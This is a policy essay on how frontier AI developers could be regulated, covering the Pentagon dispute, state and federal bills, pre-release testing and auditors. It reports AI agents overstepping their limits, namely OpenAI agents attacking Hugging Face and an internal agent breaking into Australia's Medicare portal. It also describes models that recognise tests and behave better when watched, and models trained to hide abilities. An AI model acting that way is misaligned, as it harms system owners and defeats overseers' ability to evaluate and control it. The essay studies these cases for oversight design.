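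The Pentagon answered that the executive should decide, within the law. Elected leaders are responsible for national defence, and they can keep operational details secret, which is not possible in a contract negotiation. The executive can also limit itself. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". However, a defence secretary can rewrite a directive, and a standard of "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. American agencies have bought phone-location records from data brokers without a warrant. AI makes it much easier to turn such records into a picture of somebody's life, and Congress wrote most surveillance law before that was possible.

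Legislation is the best way to settle the outer limits, since it would bind every supplier and outlast a change of defence secretary. Congress made a small start in its defence act for 2025, which declared that AI should not compromise the principle that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But legislators are slow and may know little about classified programmes. They could also vote for broader military use than Anthropic would accept, and the company would then have to decide whether to sell.

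The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If somebody later uses such a system for ordinary policing, the act applies. A developer that also sells its general-purpose model to civilians probably keeps its duties for that model, but those duties don't limit how an army may use it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, observes that the American dispute could not have taken the same form in Europe. Each European country would still have to find its limits on military AI in national law and the law of war.

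A statute on government use would need to define the prohibited uses more exactly than Anthropic's two phrases do. "Fully autonomous" could describe a drone that chooses human targets, but also the missile-defence systems that navies have used for decades, which fire faster than a person can react. The statute would need to define "mass surveillance" by how many people an agency searches and whether it has a warrant. Agencies would have to log uses that come close to either limit and show the logs to cleared inspectors and congressional committees, because the public cannot see classified work.

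The statute should also distinguish declining to buy from blacklisting. The Pentagon needs to be free to drop a supplier whose terms don't suit it. Barring that supplier's products from every contractor's Pentagon work is a much more severe measure, and Congress could require evidence of sabotage, foreign control or a serious technical defect before an official uses it. Otherwise, a developer could install safeguards that one law requires, and the Pentagon could treat the resulting refusals as a security risk under another.

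## What developers would have to do before release

No American law on frontier models yet requires a developer to install a particular safeguard before release. State laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and test results. The bills before Congress in December 2026 would require anything from outside checks on those plans to a licence for every new model. As the requirements get stricter, more people see the developer's evidence and the developer has less say in the final decision on release.

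### From disclosure to licence

The weakest duty is to publish safety information. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, how it tests for that capability, what protections it then applies, and how it guards its model weights. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers must also publish a report before releasing or modifying a frontier model, covering its capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. After a critical safety incident, developers have 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but allows 72 hours for incident reports.

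These laws make a developer's promises enforceable but let it choose its own limits. SB 53 also lets it change those limits if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore lawfully drop a promise like Anthropic's old pledge to pause. It could also publish alarming test results and release the model the same day, as long as its framework allowed that. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade any release creating an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act relies on disclosure. Disclosure does at least help outsiders, who in 2024 couldn't confirm about half of what companies had promised the White House.

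The EU's AI Act goes further and requires developers to reduce the risk itself. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must assess and mitigate that risk and test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign the code study four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. They decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable and go ahead only if the model stays within that level. They also send the European Commission's AI Office a report before putting the model on the market, and in most cases they must bring in independent evaluators. The AI Office can challenge their conclusions, but developers do not need its approval to release the model.

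In an audit, someone outside the company checks the developer's claims. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to undergo such audits under a law called SB 315. California is also about to begin approving and supervising organisations that verify AI risks. The White House has moved towards external audits too, but without a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

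An audit can check only whether a developer followed its safety framework, or also whether its safety practices are adequate. One federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally included both kinds, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Large developers would have needed a certificate that they complied with a framework they had chosen, while a licensed organisation would have judged whether very large developers' safety practices were adequate. Suppose a framework promises ten tests of hacking ability. A developer that runs all ten properly passes a compliance audit, even if the results are alarming. An adequacy audit would also cover whether ten tests were enough and whether the safeguards suited the results. This takes much more expertise, and someone must first decide what counts as adequate.

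With government testing, developers cannot choose their tester. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier bill in the U.S. Congress, presented federal testing mainly as a source of data for later oversight. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government reviews now. According to MeriTalk, he argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, favours private verifiers, arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet and that licensing private organisations would draw money and talent into inventing them. Both arguments have merit, and a law could leave most testing to private organisations while the government handled anything that depends on classified knowledge.

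Testing alone doesn't stop a release. If officials have the power to block one, they can do so when they find danger, but the developer may proceed until then. Senate negotiators were drafting such a power in September, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The draft would have let companies challenge decisions in federal court. It would also have created a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, a legal standard that courts would have had to interpret. The negotiators were still arguing about who should run the tests and had published no text.

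Under a licence, the developer may not proceed until officials agree. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. Some proposals would license the company as well as the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, with reapproval every ten years. The framework would also require federal approval before high-risk systems are released. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go beyond licensing by barring the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

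### The bills before Congress in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency do the testing.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that a new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess developers. That version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text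 had followed, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three Commerce bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day, and a discussion draft followed. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.) Their bill would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Jacobs also promises emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

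SAFE is also the only one of these bills that would directly limit how fast a company improves its models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A developer could break such a limit with a model it never sells, so this duty would start long before release. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

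Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Three months earlier, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said that legislation should require every company to have them. His bill would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which would at least bring the practice under published law.

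Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

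| Bill | Who tests | What the developer must show | Who decides on release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | That it manages risk properly. There is no federal safety standard to meet. | The developer, unless the government blocks a dangerous model | The July version's emergency power covered it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | That the model meets government standards | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks the model | Yes, with tests beforehand |
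| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Enough to win approval | The regulator, by granting or refusing approval | The approval requirement applies to release |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | That it has followed the NSA's recommendations | The NSA, unless it misses its deadline | Probably not, since review comes before release or deployment |

The last of these bills would create a licence with a time limit. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the agency didn't finish its review in time. The deadline would protect companies from the slow, unexplained delays that Leicht feared, but understaffing would lead to unreviewed releases. If five developers each submitted six new or substantially modified models a year, the NSA would have 30 reviews to do. On average, about two and a half would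 be under way at any time if each took 30 days, or about five if each took 60. A developer might also gain by submitting several models together, because the NSA would be less likely to finish in time. Congress could reduce the risk of unreviewed releases by charging a fee that paid for more reviewers, or by letting a court extend the deadline when the agency had found something serious.

Internal use matters because a duty that starts at release would not have applied to the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for evaluations before both internal and external deployment. The coalition also wanted the government, not companies, to set the standards. A rule on internal use is hard to draft because developers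 have to run a model to test it. A sensible rule would allow immediate testing in an isolated environment but require a check before staff or other AI systems used the model for real work.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic also wrote its own bill and shared it privately with lawmakers. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent risk that over 50 people would die or be badly hurt, or that damage would exceed $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically, and developers could pay them as long as the payment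 didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found such an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report it.

According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, critics doubted that the government could ever use a blocking power with such a high threshold. The critics also objected to letting companies pay their evaluators and to overriding state laws. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had advocated since June, but Ramzanali and Lenhart think it went beyond Anthropic's public position. The company has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

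The critics are probably right about the threshold. SB 53 also uses the figures of fifty people and $1 billion, but to help define the risks that a developer must plan for and report, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act. The word "imminent" makes the limit stricter, because harm from a model that nobody outside the company can use is rarely imminent. The Hugging Face breach, with no injuries and far less than $1 billion in known damage, would not have justified an order. Anthropic had lost its two best models for nearly three weeks over a disputed weakness, so it had an understandable reason to want a narrow power. A narrow power can be useful, but this one might not apply to any plausible danger before release.

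On 30 November Amodei published an outline that asked for more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the outline's proposals, including mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent testing backed by a government power to block. Evaluators would have "employee-like access", and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. The rewritten draft will be a better guide to what Anthropic would accept, because an outline commits the company to less than bill text would.

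### One model under four regimes

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March 2027 and wants to release it on 1 April. In the developer's own tests, with all safeguards on, the model breaks into a simulated company network in 12 of 100 attempts. Nobody is sure how well the simulation predicts attacks on real networks. The table shows what would happen to this model under four possible laws. The 30-day test comes from the American AI Security Act, while the times for the audit and the licence are invented.

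| Law | What happens | Release date | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes the result with the model | 1 April | Nobody has to prove the model safe. The state may later try to prove that the developer misreported its tests or broke its own framework. |
| Audit before release | An auditor spends six weeks checking the developer's procedures | 12 April | The developer must satisfy the auditor that it followed its framework |
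| Power to block on evidence | Officials test the model for 30 days | 1 April, unless they act | The government must prove that the model is dangerous |
| Licence | The agency asks for more tests and takes four months | 1 July at the earliest | The developer must prove that the model is safe enough |

Officials with the power to block a model's release would probably have to allow this one, because 12 successes in a simulation don't prove that anyone will suffer harm. Officials who grant licences could refuse one on the same evidence, because it doesn't prove that nobody will. When the science is this uncertain, who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome before anyone runs a test.

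Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA might tell the developer to strengthen its safeguards until the model succeeded in fewer than 2 of 100 attempts, and the developer would have to comply. But if the NSA used its extension and still hadn't finished by 30 April, the developer could release the model on 1 May without changing anything.

Mistakes also cause different harms. If the model is harmless, the licence deprives defenders of it for three months. If it is dangerous, the disclosure law lets attackers use it from 1 April, although the disclosure also warns their targets. If there were a meaningful limit for the test, a legislature could publish it and use it to divide the burden of proof. Developers could release a model below the limit unless the government proved it dangerous, and would have to hold back a model above the limit until they proved that its safeguards worked.

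### What a pass mark requires

If a release depends on a test, another competent team has to be able to repeat the test and get a similar result. Everyone also needs to know beforehand which results count as a failure. The testers need a way to account for a model that behaves better in tests than in use.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation relies on tests for severe risks and on outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these tests and audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. For particular dangers, the methods are slightly more developed than this objection implies.

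Cybersecurity has many repeatable tests. Cybench, which Stanford researchers released in 2024, gives models 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and anyone can count how many a model solves. Evaluators also build simulated networks and record how far into them a model gets. These tests go out of date quickly, since models may learn published solutions or solve every task. There is no agreed limit on hacking ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its highest cyber threshold at a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for hacking.

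Biology is further behind. The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test contains 322 questions about laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22 percent of the questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 44 percent. Another team can easily repeat the test, but answering questions about laboratory work is very different from growing a virus. No responsible laboratory would test the last steps of making a weapon.

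Developers therefore also study whether a model helps people plan. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored 25 percent on average with only the internet and 63 percent when they also had Claude Opus 4. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution. That was reasonable for a company deciding about its own product, but a regulator would need to know which score should stop a release.

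Companies disagree even about how to define such a limit. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that Meta's framework required protections only if a model had every ability needed for a particular threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act if it had only some of them. Two similar models could therefore get opposite results. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion don't solve this, because they measure harm in the world, and there is no agreed method for predicting that harm from a test score.

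Even with an agreed limit, it takes a lot of testing to show that a failure is rare. Suppose a law requires that a model give dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below the limit, testers need that chance to be at most 5 percent when *p* equals the limit, which gives

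*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

If the limit is one failure in 1,000 attempts, developers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Software can run those attempts in an afternoon. But an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts against a model exactly at the limit could still expect about ten successes, and attackers may think of methods that the testers didn't.

Developers need more tests if the model can recognise some of them, which Bengio and colleagues found was happening more often. Let *r* be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it behaves perfectly in those. Only the rest can reveal a failure, so the number needed rises to about 3/(*p*(1 − *r*)). If the model recognises 90 percent of tests, developers need 30,000 clean attempts instead of 3,000, and if it recognises all of them, no number of attempts is enough.

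Researchers have partial remedies for models that recognise tests or hide abilities. They can build tests from records of real use, which are harder to recognise as tests. In 2024 researchers trained models to hide abilities unless given a password, and found that further training on a few good examples often brought the abilities back. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. These methods catch models that would otherwise pass, but they can't rule out hidden abilities or misbehaviour.

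Cybersecurity therefore has repeatable tests but no agreed limit, while biology has repeatable tests for only some of the steps towards a weapon. Neither field has a reliable way to test a model that recognises when it is being tested. Congress could still set provisional limits, since the first limits on chemicals and nuclear material also involved judgement. A pass would justify a monitored release to a small group of users before release to everyone. A failure would be more informative than a pass, because a model that does something dangerous in a test is certainly capable of it.

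### Restricting firms that did not cause the harm

Some critics would object to restricting releases even if the tests were good. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call government action extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens firms that aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The June letter to Anthropic did all three. A licensing statute would still do the first two, but Congress would have debated and passed it. By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, a formal rule is therefore less extraordinary than the informal pressure it would replace.

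Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that restriction gains little time, because open-weight models are only months behind. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce for longer would have to restrict open models too, and then perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. Their example is a 1995 bill, introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly helped a crime.

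Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks from any source. Schools, hospitals and power companies would get help finding flaws in their software, and manufacturers would screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. Freely available automated tools have long been far better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that if a country relies on restriction alone, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could leave it undefended.

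Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, objects to licensed verifiers, which both FRONTIER and MONITOR would use. Stout argues that the verifiers would need access to private systems and the power to withdraw certificates, so a supposedly market-based scheme would need a large enforcement apparatus. Stout thinks policy should instead target dangerous capabilities and who can get them, with clear rules against particular kinds of misuse and perhaps identity checks for the most sensitive access.

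These arguments are persuasive about misuse of ordinary software flaws, which companies can patch, but less so about irreversible harm. The law usually lets people act and makes them pay for any damage afterwards. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained that this works badly when the harm could exceed what the responsible party can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. An epidemic could meet both conditions, and it would mostly harm people who had never used the model or agreed to the risk. According to AP, Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. That is a chief executive's guess, but when the people creating a risk describe it in those terms, it is hard to argue that everyone else should have no say in it.

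Suppose a 60-day review before release costs the developer and its customers $500 million in lost benefits, and a disastrous release would cost $100 billion. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. Reviewing a model with no new dangerous abilities probably wouldn't lower it that much, so reviewing every minor update would be wasteful. The calculation leaves out lives lost, and nobody can estimate the probabilities well.

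The claim that developers didn't commit the harm also depends on the harm. If a criminal uses a released model to rob a bank, the criminal is mainly responsible. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face because of a test the company itself ran, not because a customer told them to. A duty to contain a model before using it internally therefore restricts the party that would cause the harm. Regulators already impose similar duties on other dangerous workplaces, including laboratories that hold pathogens.

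Resilience doesn't replace these duties. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this when they write that tests before release could give defenders more time, and they admit that governments have a poor record of paying for resilience. A 60-day delay helps very little unless hospitals and software maintainers hear about it and can use the time to patch their systems. Congress could therefore require officials who delay a model because of a particular danger to promptly warn the people who would have to defend against it, as far as they can without helping attackers.

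## Who would check compliance and impose penalties

Any law that regulates AI developers needs someone to find out when they break it. Suppose an employee suspects that her company skipped two of the ten tests in its safety framework before it released a model. An authority has to receive her report, get the test records and decide whether the company broke the law. If it did, the authority may order it to run the missing tests or pay a penalty, and the company needs somewhere to appeal.

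The table shows who can take each step. New York's column describes the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

| Step | EU | California | New York | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a report | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody has a general duty to report |
| Investigate | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model | The Attorney General | The new office and the Attorney General | CAISI tests models only if the developer agrees |
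| Find a breach | The European Commission | A court | A court | There is no frontier safety statute to breach |
| Give an order | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | SB 53 gives no power to block a model for being dangerous | The RAISE Act gives no such power either | The Commerce Department can restrict exports |
| Penalise | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Only for breaking other laws |
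| Hear an appeal | The EU's courts | State courts | State courts | Federal courts, with little review of export decisions |

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, handles almost every stage of enforcement before an appeal. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. Before it fines a developer, it must disclose its preliminary findings and let the developer respond, a protection that Anthropic did not get in June. In California and New York, the Attorney General has to persuade a judge to impose a penalty. In Illinois, SB 315 will also require a private auditor to check compliance.

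Skipping the tests would probably violate California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The EU's AI Office could demand the records and run the tests itself. No US federal agency would have a case unless the company had publicly claimed to have run all ten tests. The Federal Trade Commission might then treat the claim as deceptive.

### Staff and powers

CAISI is part of NIST, which is a measurement agency, not a regulator. It can't force developers to hand over models or fine them. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its own records for misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, OpenAI would spend $10 million within 20 days.

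The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers and more staff. The Commission announced in 2024 that the office would employ more than 140 people, but they also work on research, industrial policy and international cooperation, so only some of them can examine frontier models.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a requirement to have models assessed before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. But the number of people needed may be quite small. If developers submitted 30 models a year and each review took eight specialists six weeks, the work would take 1,440 person-weeks, or about 33 full-time specialists, plus lawyers and investigators. Paying them enough would be difficult because the developers are hiring the same people at salaries that the ordinary civil service can't match.

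Congress has given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the main bank regulators their own pay scales, and it has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recover most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. A levy of $50 million a year on frontier developers would be less than 0.1% of the largest developer's revenue. The levy should be compulsory and fixed in advance, because an agency that had to negotiate its budget with five companies would soon lose its independence.

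### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that supervises American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in a summer 2026 essay. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

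An industry body could pay industry salaries and update a technical standard without waiting for Congress. Its staff would know how developers work. But FINRA is only partly private. A 1938 law let brokers' associations register with the SEC and discipline their members, and most firms that deal in securities with the public must now belong to FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules. A firm that FINRA penalises can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

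FINRA enforces federal securities law, which its members didn't write, as well as its own rules. It also depends on the SEC, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court told it not to expel Alpine Securities until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought a private body probably couldn't have the last word on who may work in the industry.

A self-regulatory body for AI set up today would have no federal safety statute to enforce and no agency overseeing it. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official whom Ramzanali and Lenhart quote, concludes that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but can't replace one. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC overseeing it, and expects an AI body without such an agency to do worse.

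The small number of members is another problem. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so its budget doesn't depend much on any one of them, and honest brokers gain when it expels a dishonest one. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. In a body of five, each member would judge direct competitors and supply perhaps a fifth of the budget. The members might go easy on one another, or the largest might use the rules against a newcomer. Hassabis's idea seems better suited to writing technical standards, which a public agency could adopt or reject, than to deciding whether a member such as Google has broken the law.

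### Who pays the auditors and what they may see

Most American proposals have settled on private auditors as a compromise. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", as he put it in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also make auditors more lenient if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed.

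The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI, because a model's ability to deceive is harder to measure than smoke, but assigning the auditors and paying them from a central fund would be just as easy.

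*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent checker as someone the developer neither pays nor controls, even if that person works inside the developer's building. Anthropic's draft bill is weak by this standard. It bars payment that depends on the result, which rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator would still know that an unfavorable one might lose it next year's contract.

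Access matters as much as pay. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, as saying that the investigators worked unpaid, lacked some relevant files, and relied on $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. He said the public still didn't know how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate, but an auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

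A statute should therefore give auditors the right to read internal logs, question staff, and run their own tests on unreleased models, with computing power that the developer can't withdraw. In return, auditors would have to keep trade secrets, except when reporting to the regulator. Without that exception, an auditor who found something alarming could tell only the company that had caused it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that, at most laboratories today, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

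Someone also has to decide who counts as an auditor. California has gone furthest on this, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The March version of the bill also banned conflicts of interest and gave the state a way to receive complaints about misconduct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

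The other law, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating them. Working groups will help identify the standards, and each organisation will report every year to the agency and the legislature. The digest does not mention any duty for developers to hire one. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records a final Assembly vote of 67 to 6, perhaps because the version that passed requires so little of developers.

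The White House is moving faster than California, but the September accord carries no penalty for missing a date, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, and a year before California's deadline for its own scheme.

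| Body | Source of its power | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | Statute | It can compel evidence and doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill | Salaries, and budgets that a hostile Congress can cut |
| Private auditors under public supervision | A legal duty to have an audit, and accreditation | They can hire quickly and try different methods | They will favour developers that choose and pay them |
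| Industry body | Compulsory membership, with an agency above it | Technical knowledge and speed | Five members would be judging one another |

Because there are so few frontier developers, the agency should do most of the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessments might be faster than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. Private auditors could do the routine checks, provided the agency assigned them, paid them from the levy, and sometimes repeated their tests.

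### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

None of these bodies can investigate an incident that nobody reports. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. It broke into the portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

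OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

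The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained about the delay, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise. He told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

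Existing and proposed deadlines would have been much shorter if they had applied. The dates below are based on the assumption that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest date consistent with the documents.

| Law or code | Time to report after discovery | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU Code of Practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
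| California SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 15 days | 27 August |
| What OpenAI did | At least 29 days | 10 September |

But most of these rules probably wouldn't have covered the breach. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly count an incident only if it causes serious harm, and the theft of a table of medical statistics does not. The Kill Switch Act leaves out incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI said this one happened while it was evaluating a model. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June that later became the FRONTIER Act, would have handled the question of harm better. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident didn't require actual harm, although it left out models that deceive their developers.

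A report under any of these laws would also have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York, Brussels or Washington. None of the four was designed to ensure that Australia was notified. This omission is strange because the owner of a hacked system is usually the only one who can repair it. A sensible rule would require two notices, one to the regulator and one to the victim. It could also remove Kwon's reason for waiting by splitting the report into stages, as the EU's general cybersecurity law does, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

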